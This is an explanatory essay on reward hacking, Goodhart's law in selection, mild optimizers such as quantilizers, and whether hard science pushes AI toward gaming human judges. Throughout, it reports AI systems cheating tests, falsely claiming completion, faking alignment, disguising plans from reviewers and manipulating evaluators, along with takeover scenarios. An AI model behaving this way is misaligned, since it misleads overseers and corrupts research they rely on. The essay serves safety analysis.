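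All these fixes depend on someone noticing the loophole. As Wen and colleagues patched their environment, their agents kept finding new ways to exploit it. Anthropic is trying to repair or remove faulty training environments but warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from exploiting the loopholes that remain in its grader. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable. A model that does so is following instructions, so training does not reward it for going against the developer's wishes. The developer omits this permission when deploying the model.

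The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic, who gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it on real coding environments. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage research and pretend to be aligned. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, describing the cheating as acceptable during training removed this wider misbehaviour, though the model still learned to cheat.

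Højmark and colleagues are more cautious and call the method a partial remedy. They cite a later finding by Dubiński and co-authors that common interventions can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A model that behaves well without the permission might therefore still behave badly when a prompt resembles its training.

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop cheating from spreading into sabotage or deception, but it does not make the cheating itself less rewarding. A research agent trained this way may not try to harm anyone, but it may still submit the best of fifty runs that differ only by chance.

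## Optimization strength and its limits

A research agent that submits the best of fifty runs may be exaggerating its result, but picking the best of many candidates is also how people find good drugs. Whether harder selection helps or hurts depends mostly on the errors in the score. One can write

score = value + error

where value is what the gatekeeper is meant to secure, and error is everything else that moves the score, including luck, mistakes and gaming.

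### Ordinary errors

Suppose value and error are independent, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the errors average zero. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads. The variances of value and error then add up to the variance of the score, and value accounts for its own share of any unusually high score:

expected value = average value + (score − average score) × var(value) ÷ (var(value) + var(error))

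Say a company runs small trials of many migraine drugs. The drugs prevent an average of one headache day a month, with a variance of 1, and the trials' errors also have a variance of 1. A drug that scores 4 is 3 days above the average. Because the variances are equal, half of that excess is luck on average, so the drug's expected benefit is 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5 days a month.

The top scorer out of 10 such drugs has an expected benefit 1.1 days above the average. This rises to 1.8 days with 100 drugs and 2.7 with 10,000. Choosing from more drugs keeps helping, with diminishing returns, but the expected error in the top score grows as fast as the expected benefit, so the gap between the score and the true benefit widens. If the errors had a variance of 9, only a tenth of the top score's excess over the average would be real, and the top scorer out of 100 drugs would have an expected benefit just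 0.8 days above the average.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies this to research by treating a reported gain as the best of K attempts. AI makes each attempt easier, so K rises and reported gains become more exaggerated.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never extreme. Extreme errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, because the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as its size grows. Research errors may sometimes be heavy-tailed, since a column of data in the wrong units can inflate an effect by almost any amount.

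Imagine 10,000 papers whose true quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Ordinary errors in their scores also have a variance of 1. In a second version of the example, 100 of the papers, chosen at random, also contain a blunder that adds between 20 and 1,000 points. A journal accepts the highest scorers:

| Share accepted | Average quality, ordinary errors only | Average quality with blunders | Accepted papers that contain a blunder |
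|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2% |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Top 5% | 1.46 | 1.22 | 20% |
| Top 2% | 1.71 | 0.94 | 50% |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0 | 100% |

When some papers contain blunders, the journal does best by accepting around the top 5%. If it accepts only the top 1%, it does no better than choosing at random, because most of those papers contain blunders, which occur at random, and papers with blunders are no better than average.

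*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the error is heavy-tailed, the value has a much thinner tail, and the two are independent, then the expected value of what passes approaches the average of all the options as the acceptance threshold rises without limit. An extremely high score could come from a huge value or a huge error. When huge errors are far more common than huge values, such a score is evidence of an error and almost no evidence of high value. If the error's tail is thin enough, as with a normal distribution, and value has no upper limit, the expected value instead keeps rising with the threshold.

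*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that there is also a middle case. If value has a ceiling and the errors' tail is exactly exponential, harder selection helps up to a plateau and then makes no difference.

It is hard to tell in advance which case applies. The top 1% of scores has little effect on a choice among 10 options but almost entirely determines a choice among 1,000. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, where the errors were slightly heavier-tailed than normal, selection still looked beneficial with 512 candidates, although the theory guarantees an eventual decline. A journal that tests its scoring on a few hundred papers therefore can't conclude that the scoring would be safe for a million.

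The evidence from AI systems about tails is fairly reassuring. Kwa and his co-authors found that the scores from two open reward models, which learn to score answers as people would, were mostly consistent with thin tails. When Gui and colleagues used learned scores to choose among real answers, they found few failures, all in code generation. But the public data they used had only 32 answers per question, so the selection was weak.

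### Errors that people add on purpose

Gaming adds error deliberately, and teams with weak results have more reason to do it. This makes error depend on value, so selection can do harm even without heavy tails. Suppose authors add, on average, 1.5 points of gaming for every point of quality a paper lacks. A paper one point worse than average then scores half a point above average, and a paper one point better scores half a point below, so a journal that selects harder gets worse papers. If authors added only half a point of gaming for each missing point, higher scores would still indicate better papers, but less clearly.

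Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. So a journal could still pick the best papers in a field where all authors exaggerate equally, though a fixed threshold such as p < 0.05 would let more papers through. Wahi also describes a case where the error was very uneven. A revised prompt raised an AI system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

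Bad options can also win simply because their scores vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice among a language model's answers as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups' scores are normal, and wrong answers have a lower average but a wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

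n = exp( (difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

candidates. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Applied to research, suppose sound studies score one point higher than flawed ones on average, with standard deviations of 1 for the sound studies and 1.3 for the flawed ones. The crossover then comes at about 260 studies. If the flawed studies had a standard deviation of 1.5, it would come at about 7. This is a plausible description of small, careless studies, whose estimates vary more than those of large, careful ones.

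*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful, and finds that which one applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent and finds that the relationship between them matters too. For research gatekeepers, this relationship seems more important than the tail, because researchers choose how much error to add.

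### Optimizing a learned score

The classic measurement of how true quality responds to optimization is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Judgments from people would have cost too much, so a large reward model took their place and supplied the "true" score. Smaller reward models learned from its judgments, and the researchers then optimized language models against the smaller ones. They either picked the highest-scoring of n answers or used reinforcement learning. As optimization increased, the true score rose, peaked and fell. For the best of n answers, the true gain followed

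gain = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln(n) − (n − 1) ÷ n

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, α is how quickly the gain rises at first, and β is how quickly it erodes. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers gives a gain of 0.83. The gain reaches its peak of 1.0 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, so the first ten answers provide most of the benefit. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

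Independent normal errors cannot produce a fall, so another kind of error must have caused this one. Gao and his co-authors attribute it mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. Kwa and colleagues found thin tails in later reward models and suspect that the errors depended on the quality of the answers. These explanations are compatible, since unfamiliar answers may be both worse and overrated.

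Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a formula for the effect of data:

best achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln(M) and K)

M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, and K is the limit on optimization, measured as d² above. Once K exceeds roughly ln(M), further optimization adds nothing and risks a decline. The formula's dependence on M closely fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. By this rule, ten times as much feedback supports a search through roughly ten times as many answers. But the gain grows very slowly, by only about 40% from 600 to 300,000 comparisons if the formula is taken literally.

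*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In other cases, performance hardly rises before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model being trained for legal reasoning and found that, between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, its reward rose while its accuracy on unseen questions fell from 50% to 33%. Over all of training, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, and its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Wahi lists four possible patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery, so optimizing an imperfect score does not necessarily produce a rise and then a fall.

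Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty only made optimization stop sooner. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely under heavy-tailed errors, because a model can behave normally almost all the time and still get an enormous score from very rare, huge errors. Picking the best of n answers may be safer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that this method avoids the severe version of the failure for one broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

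### Satisficers

If too much optimization is harmful, one remedy is mild optimization, which means building systems to stop short of the highest-scoring option. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers some theoretical support. In its model, an extremely capable system that pursues a fixed, imperfect goal tends to cause a catastrophe, while one with the right limit on its capabilities produces valuable outcomes. The model doesn't specify where that limit lies in practice.

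The oldest kind of mild optimizer is the satisficer, which the economist Herbert Simon described in the 1950s. It accepts the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best.

Satisficing is little help against p-hacking, because research gatekeepers also apply a threshold. An agent that accepts any p-value below 0.05 will try analyses until one passes. For a useless drug, that takes 20 independent tests on average, which is very little effort for an AI agent. A maximizer would keep searching for a p-value of 0.0001, so the satisficer searches less, but the useless drug passes either way.

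A satisficer may also search for a very long time if nothing good enough turns up. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a simple satisficing learner never settles down when its standard is too high. An agent that must find a large, significant effect of a useless drug is in a similar position. If only extreme scores meet the standard, the satisficer has the same problem as the journal that accepts only the top 1%.

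Satisficing works better when honest work usually passes. A comment on Ryan Carey's post *when to use quantilization* (2019) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If they get a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning can ignore the test and still expect to reach it, though bad teachers will teach to the test. Labs that run large studies of real effects are like the good teachers. A reply in the same discussion objects that all the teachers might exploit the test as far as they can.

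A better approach may be to change what counts as good enough. The agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) aim for a target range, then use safety criteria to choose among the options that meet it. A research agent could aim to estimate the migraine drug's effect to within half a headache day, whatever that effect is, and prefer the analysis closest to its original plan. It would then have no reason to look for a small p-value, though its user still might if journals continue to reject null results.

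### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed another kind of mild optimizer, the quantilizer, in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It works as follows:

1. Start from a base distribution, which is the range of things people ordinarily do and how often they do each.
2. Rank these actions by score.
3. Pick at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative frequencies.

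The random choice limits how likely any harm can be. Suppose an action makes up a share s of ordinary behaviour. If it falls outside the top fraction, the quantilizer never picks it. If it falls inside, it makes up s ÷ q of that fraction. Adding this up over all harmful actions gives

chance of harm ≤ ordinary chance of harm ÷ q

A harm is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. If 1% of ordinary papers are gamed, a paper picked from the top 10% has at most a 10% chance of being gamed, and in the top 1%, every paper could be gamed. The table of blunders reaches this limit because every paper with a blunder outscores all the others. If gaming did not affect scores, the share of gamed papers would stay at 1% for any q.

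The bound holds even if nobody knows which papers are gamed. Carey recounts Taylor's proof that no other method has a better guarantee without putting less weight on high-scoring actions. A method that puts far more weight on a single action could choose a very harmful one.

However, the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If 20% of ordinary papers are p-hacked, the top 20% could consist entirely of p-hacked papers. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. In research, Registered Reports might be a reasonable source. If 0.1% of them were gamed, a quantilizer that picked from their top 10% would choose a gamed one at most 1% of the time.

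Choosing each step of a project separately also weakens the bound. An agent that picks its outcome measure, its sample and its statistical model each from the top 10% can make a particular combination up to 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times as likely as in ordinary practice. The agent should therefore rank and choose among complete projects.

A more serious problem for research is that restraint by individual authors does little if a journal then selects their most impressive results. Suppose every author picks from the top 10% of ordinary papers, and the journal prints the highest-scoring 10% of submissions. The printed papers are then the top 1% of ordinary papers, and all of them could be gamed even though each author optimized only mildly.

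### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending a search or training run before true quality starts to fall. The decision to stop has to depend on something other than the score, or it is optional stopping.

The journal in the blunder example would do best by accepting about the top 5%. It could discover this by trying to replicate some papers from each band of scores and finding that those in the highest band replicate poorly. Gui and colleagues use a similar method for AI systems. They check answers in one half of the data to set a limit on the search, and test the limit on the other half. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no checked answers. They split the scores into two bell curves and assume that the one with the higher average contains the correct answers. That assumption would be dangerous in a field where gamed papers score highest.

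Stopping too soon also sacrifices reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule that prevented the decline in every case but gave up 10% to 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the size and type of task.

### Discoveries forgone

A quantilizer can give up more quality. With ordinary errors only, a random paper from the top 10% has an expected quality of 1.24, compared with 2.7 for the top scorer out of 10,000. The quantilizer's bound also limits good outcomes as much as bad ones. If one ordinary project in a million leads to a breakthrough, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing such a project. Carey therefore recommends quantilizers only for tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts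 that limited optimization will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure, because it restricts all of a system's planning.

How much a satisficer loses depends on what it counts as good enough. A satisficer that accepts the first publishable result will often miss a more important one that would have taken another month of work.

The losses from caution are greatest where the gatekeeper is most reliable. An agent that stayed close to what mathematicians ordinarily do would almost certainly not have found the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI released in October 2026. Strong search was much less risky there than in most research because Lean checked the proof. Caution is more worthwhile when the gatekeeper is less reliable. If the journal in the example accepts the top 5% of papers instead of the top 1%, their average quality falls by 22% when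 there are no blunders, but rises from 0 to 1.22 when there are.

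## The argument that hard science means optimizing against people

Science looks like a comparatively safe use of powerful AI if the only opponent is nature. The opposing argument starts from where the system gets its score. People judge its work, or build the graders that do, and a system that searches hard enough for a high score may start to work on the judges as well as the science. In steps:

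1. Gatekeepers' verdicts decide which research systems, and which of their habits, survive.
2. In places the system can reach, the verdict and the truth come apart.
3. Stronger optimization finds those places.
4. Gaming is sometimes cheaper than being right.
5. To game human judges, a system has to model and influence people, which is the ability that makes adversarial tasks dangerous.

The conclusion is that strong optimization on scientific tasks becomes partly adversarial.

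The first four premises lead only to gaming, which need not involve people. An agent can copy answers from an unlocked folder without learning anything about anyone. Premise 5 introduces people, but it applies only where the easiest way to get a good verdict involves influencing a human judge. Because the conclusion says "partly", a system that got 95% of its score from chemistry and 5% from flattering a committee would satisfy it.

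### A cancer drug candidate

Imagine a company that trains an AI system to propose cancer drugs. The system designs a compound, orders tests on mice and writes a report, and five scientists rate the report from 1 to 10. The company trains the system on these ratings. The system writes 1,000 reports a year, and the company tests the drugs from the two highest-rated reports in patients. After about eight years, it finds out whether those drugs prolong lives.

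The five scientists supply nearly all the feedback (premise 1). Survival results will arrive for only two reports in a thousand, and only after the company has replaced the system.

A drug can also impress the scientists without helping patients (premise 2). Suppose tumours in certain strains of mice shrink in response to almost anything, and the system chooses the strain. Weak training would hardly teach it to choose those strains. If using one adds half a point to a report's average rating, and ratings vary by a couple of points anyway, the difference would be undetectable in 20 reports but obvious in 20,000. Training on 20,000 reports would teach the system to prefer those strains (premise 3).

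Say one test costs $20,000 and one compound in 200 works. Finding one that works takes 200 tests on average, or $4 million. A useless compound looks good in about one strain out of ten, so making it look good takes about ten tests, or $200,000. Gaming is then 20 times cheaper (premise 4), as long as the system can leave the failed tests out of its report.

So far the system has needed to know about mice but not about the scientists. Suppose the company now makes it report every test and has another department pick the strains. The easiest way left to raise its ratings may be to change how the report is written. One scientist always asks about dosage, another trusts any drug that works like an existing one, and all five are tired by Friday. A system that learned to use these facts would be modelling people and choosing its words for their effect (premise 5). Fixing the experiments could therefore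 shift the gaming towards the scientists. It would also make the ratings depend more on honest chemistry, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

### How well the first four premises hold

Premise 1 describes AI agents almost by definition, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the grader scored highly. It describes human scientists less well, because most of them also want to be right and would drop a finding they knew to be false.

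Outside formal proof, it is hard to dispute that verdicts sometimes differ from the truth. Premise 2 also requires that the system can reach those cases, which is more doubtful. When Thaman locked the folder of precomputed answers, the same model solved the task honestly. Engineers can make the premise false for any such cases they know about, but none of the researchers who ran the nine weak-to-strong agents had predicted the agents' hacks.

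The evidence is mixed on whether stronger optimization finds the flaws in a score. A decade of tuning on ImageNet barely changed the ranking of the models, and the large-scale mathematical searches of 2026 mostly found true theorems. But AlphaEvolve exploited its looser evaluators, and agents that Bertran and colleagues told to maximize a validation score by any means often overfitted badly. Premise 3 seems true when a search gets feedback from its score, can reach a flaw and has nothing steering it away from that flaw. The premise is much less true of people who want a better method and treat the score as a rough guide, and a quantilizer is designed to make it less true.

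Premise 4 is more plausible the harder it is to succeed honestly. The extreme case is a task with no honest solution. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, so the rates may be out of date, but the incentive to cheat comes from the task. Getting a right answer in hard science takes a lot of work, so the premise is more plausible for a cancer cure than for a routine calculation. It is less plausible if an agent can report an honest failure without being penalized.

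### Chess and the fusion rocket

In January 2024, Barnett and Gillen of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* that AI systems capable of large scientific projects will be dangerous by default. They had in mind work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so people can only describe the result they want, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell without otherwise harming the patient.

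A system that achieves such a result has to get past obstacles its designers did not foresee. There are too many for it to have memorized a response to each, so it must work out its responses as it goes and choose actions by their expected results. Barnett and Gillen argue that such a system will also tend to find loopholes in simple rules. If it is banned from making false statements, it can still mislead people by choosing which facts to reveal. The ambitious co-author's abstract for the migraine trial would have complied with such a ban, since every number in it was correct.

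Gillen once hoped that people might be able to use language models without the danger, because the models were useful without seeming to contain any process that pursued goals. He explains in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* why he gave up this hope. He argues that to be useful at a superhuman level, a system needs some model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes, or it would fail at the first new obstacle.

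In the online discussion of the report, a commenter called Simon objected that research could be more like chess. A chess program optimizes very hard within the game but does nothing to stop people from switching it off. Simon suggested that a research system might be equally harmless if its trainers judged each output by its scientific qualities and not by its effects in the world, though they would have to be careful not to reward those effects by accident.

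The two sides debated the example of a fusion rocket. Simon accepted that an AI system able to build one would be dangerous unless its makers took unusual precautions, but thought a system that only designed one from general principles probably would not be. Barnett replied that no existing simulation is good enough for designing such a rocket, so the system would have to run experiments. He also doubted that anyone could score "scientific value" without involving people. Human judges ask whether the work helps their project and whether they find it convincing, so a system has to understand them to do well. He added that it might still not aim for their approval.

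Gillen argued that chess programs are safe because legal moves are easy to check and knowing about the rest of the world does not help a program win. Neither reason applies to designing a rocket, because a good design must not fail when a real factory produces metal with a weakness in it. He then offered Simon a possible loophole. The system could design a rocket for an imaginary world similar enough to ours that the rocket would also work here, and its goals would not depend on what happens in the real world.

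That was roughly what Simon had meant. Simon expected training to produce this kind of system by default, reasoning that ignoring real consequences is simpler than predicting them. But Simon warned against simulating too much, such as the political opponents of a fusion reactor. Gillen saw no reason why ignoring consequences would be simpler. He thought the ability to handle new obstacles mattered far more than the amount of computation required. He also thought that for a task like curing cancer, the designers only know how to define success by what happens to real patients.

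Simon and Gillen narrowed their disagreement. Simon granted that a system automating all of science, including experiments, would be dangerous, and Gillen granted that a safe scientific system is possible in principle.

The weak metal example proves little about the narrower question of optimizing against people. Steel's strength doesn't depend on what the designer wants, so predicting when it will fail is ordinary engineering. Barnett and Gillen give a better example in a footnote, in which someone building the rocket tests a supplier's steel and, if it is poor, has to renegotiate or find another supplier. That involves another mind, though a company could leave the negotiating to its human staff.

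Simon's condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. A high rating from a person is an effect in the world, so trainers who reward ratings are rewarding an effect on people, even if they never look at what the rocket does. The comparison with chess therefore suits Lean, which applies fixed rules, much better than it suits a committee.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal in *AI Scientists* comes closer to chess. He wants systems that suggest scientific theories but have no goals and take no actions. He would train them to do Bayesian inference, which weighs theories by how plausible they were beforehand and how well they explain the data. If that worked, approval would not shape the system, and premise 1 would fail. People would still have to run the experiments and decide what to do with the theories.

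### What the judges have to go on

How easily a system can fool a judge depends on what the judge can check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, one can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by reading it or by finding out who wrote it and how. Researchers implicitly rely a lot on the second kind of evidence with human colleagues, because they usually have good reason to think that a colleague is mostly trying to do good research. They have less reason to think this about an AI system, so they have to evaluate its output better.

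Researchers can get evidence about an AI system's process by studying how its behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't, or by examining the model's internals. They can also evaluate its output better by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones for people or AI assistants, though Carlsmith doubts that this would let average crowdworkers assess new work in string theory.

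Carlsmith also sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The last column of this table adds a guess about where gaming would concentrate:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Likeliest target for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | One clear metric, such as how well a model predicts text | The program or data behind the number |
| Normal science | Experiments and predictions, sometimes with formal methods | The choice of experiments and analyses |
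| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing, with no answer to check afterwards | The judges themselves |

Carlsmith considers number-go-up research the easiest to evaluate, but the number may still measure the wrong thing. Most of the hacks in the earlier experiments raised a clear metric, usually by exploiting software and data. Premise 5 is most likely to hold in conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism or overall strategies for AI safety, where an author can only get a good verdict by convincing someone. Even there, a system may find a cruder method than persuasion. When Arcadia's agents had to write a persuasive blog post, they resubmitted the same text until a noisy AI judge scored it higher.

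Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science because people have a good record of evaluating it, and because companies that want to automate biology or programming have to solve the same problems to make money. He hopes that AI systems doing empirical research could then test and improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work.

One reader objected that normal science depends on conceptual judgement too. For example, one published figure for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals is roughly 1 millisecond, and another is roughly 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. The reader attributed the difference to a false assumption about what one of the experiments measured, perhaps because the chemical leaves the gap between two cells well before a cell reabsorbs it.

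Carlsmith answered that once somebody suggests this, an experiment can probably test it. The reader replied that testing works when an AI system names a flaw, but if the system reports that a paper has no flaws, nobody can confirm that it missed none. The reader's reply seems right, and reviewers of the agents' immigration analyses had the same difficulty with the 99 specifications left out of each report.

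### Errors that slip past reviewers

A system can end up getting all its mistakes past reviewers without trying to. Suppose its drafts contain 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers catch 90 of them. Training on the reviewers' approval teaches the system to avoid those 90. The work is now far better, but reviewers miss every mistake that remains, so their approval is no longer evidence that the work is right.

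Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, make this point about AI systems that do alignment research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps judge whether the next is safe to deploy. They argue that even if none of the agents is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment.

Apart from optimization pressure, they also expect AI systems to make different mistakes from people, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

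Their other main worry is about combining results. Say ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. Papers by copies of one model may well share such assumptions, because the copies have the same training and blind spots. Even if each paper's stated uncertainty is accurate, a reader who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident.

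The paper doesn't measure how often any of this happens, and human research has correlated errors too. But the mechanism is simple and depends only on the first three premises. If it is common, people debating whether AI systems will manipulate their reviewers may be overlooking this more ordinary danger.

### When nature answers late

Other researchers can still refute a false result by experiment after reviewers have approved it. This is probably the best general reason to doubt that science rewards gaming for long. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such correction usually works. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, but physicists gave the idea up after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.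 Bowkis and colleagues think it could fail altogether for AI safety, because a developer might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error in its assessment.

The cancer drug falls somewhere in between. A useless drug will not prolong lives however well its report reads, but this disciplines the system only if the bad news reaches its training. Gaming a report pays on average if

gain from a good rating > chance of a later check × penalty for failing it

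The company eventually tests the two highest-rated reports out of 1,000 in a patient trial. If it chose the two at random, the penalty for gaming would have to be more than 500 times the gain. A much smaller penalty could work because successful gaming would put a report among the highest-rated. The delay is harder to fix, since after eight years the company would be penalizing a system it no longer uses.

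A quicker check of part of the evidence might do more. If another laboratory repeated a random 5% of the mouse experiments within a month, using strains the system did not choose, a penalty of just over 20 times the gain would be enough to outweigh it on average. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, even a 100-fold penalty failed because labs copied the lucky ones that had escaped it. Reinforcement learning draws on the results of many attempts, so it should be less vulnerable to this problem than a contest that copies only the winners.

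The company also has a strong reason to want such a check, since a failed trial costs far more than some extra mice. An author who needs one publication before a job interview has less reason to want one, because the author may already have the job by the time a replication fails.

### Gaming without a model of people

Premise 5 is the weakest premise as stated. The careless labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model prospered without understanding editors, and the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard works for someone who knows nothing about the subject. Even the AI system that rewrote abstracts could succeed by keeping whichever versions scored higher. This kind of selection can defeat a human judge, which makes the task adversarial in a weak sense, but it doesn't require anything in the process to learn how people think.

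P-hacking is also a poor example of dangerous manipulation. A researcher who tries twelve rules for excluding outliers is searching through data. The result misleads readers and can do harm if doctors act on it, but practicing this kind of search does not teach anyone to win over an official or turn two colleagues against each other.

To distinguish the two kinds of gaming, the cancer company could send the system's reports to five new scientists of equal expertise whose past ratings the system had never seen. If gamed reports still got high ratings, the system would have found a weakness in the data or in the field's shared standards. If much of their advantage disappeared, the system would have learned to please the original five. The test is imperfect because most people share some weaknesses, such as a liking for confident prose.

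Some of the earlier results come closer to premise 5. A few agents tried to disguise forbidden plans from an AI reviewer, and the later version of o3 was more or less honest depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. But no agent in the research experiments described so far was caught exploiting the weaknesses of a particular person.

There are reasons to expect this to change. A system trained on human writing has already learned a lot about people, so using that knowledge may be easy. Human judges may also have less and less time for each task. Barnett and Gillen imagine an assistant that does four hours' worth of research per task and speeds up a scientist's work 30-fold. A scientist who works 12 hours a day would then oversee 360 hours of research a day, or 90 tasks, with eight minutes for each. In eight minutes a judge mostly has to rely on the system's explanation, so training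 would reward explanations that satisfy people in a hurry.

They also list ways a system with its own goals could manipulate the people around it. It might write better code for careless researchers so that they gain influence, or make suspicious colleagues look paranoid. Nobody had observed this behaviour, and it would require much more than a habit of seeking good ratings.

### Christiano's warning

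The best-known recent warning about training for high scores covers much more than science. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave it in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own are in control, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

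His reasoning overlaps with the five premises. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In the same lectures, he described a system that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals off against each other, which is the kind of influence over people that premise 5 is about.

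In an interview that month, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel summarizes Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and improving graders will work for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Christiano used to be less worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

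His forecast is an expert's judgement about AI in general, and it depends on more than the five premises. The cancer system could satisfy all five by flattering five scientists and have no other aims. A takeover also requires that gaming carry over from graders to people in general, that the system have goals beyond its task, and that it be able to act on them. The model that Anthropic trained on 80 flawed tasks provides some evidence on the first two requirements. Its gaming spread well beyond what it had practised, but apparently never turned into a goal beyond its current task.
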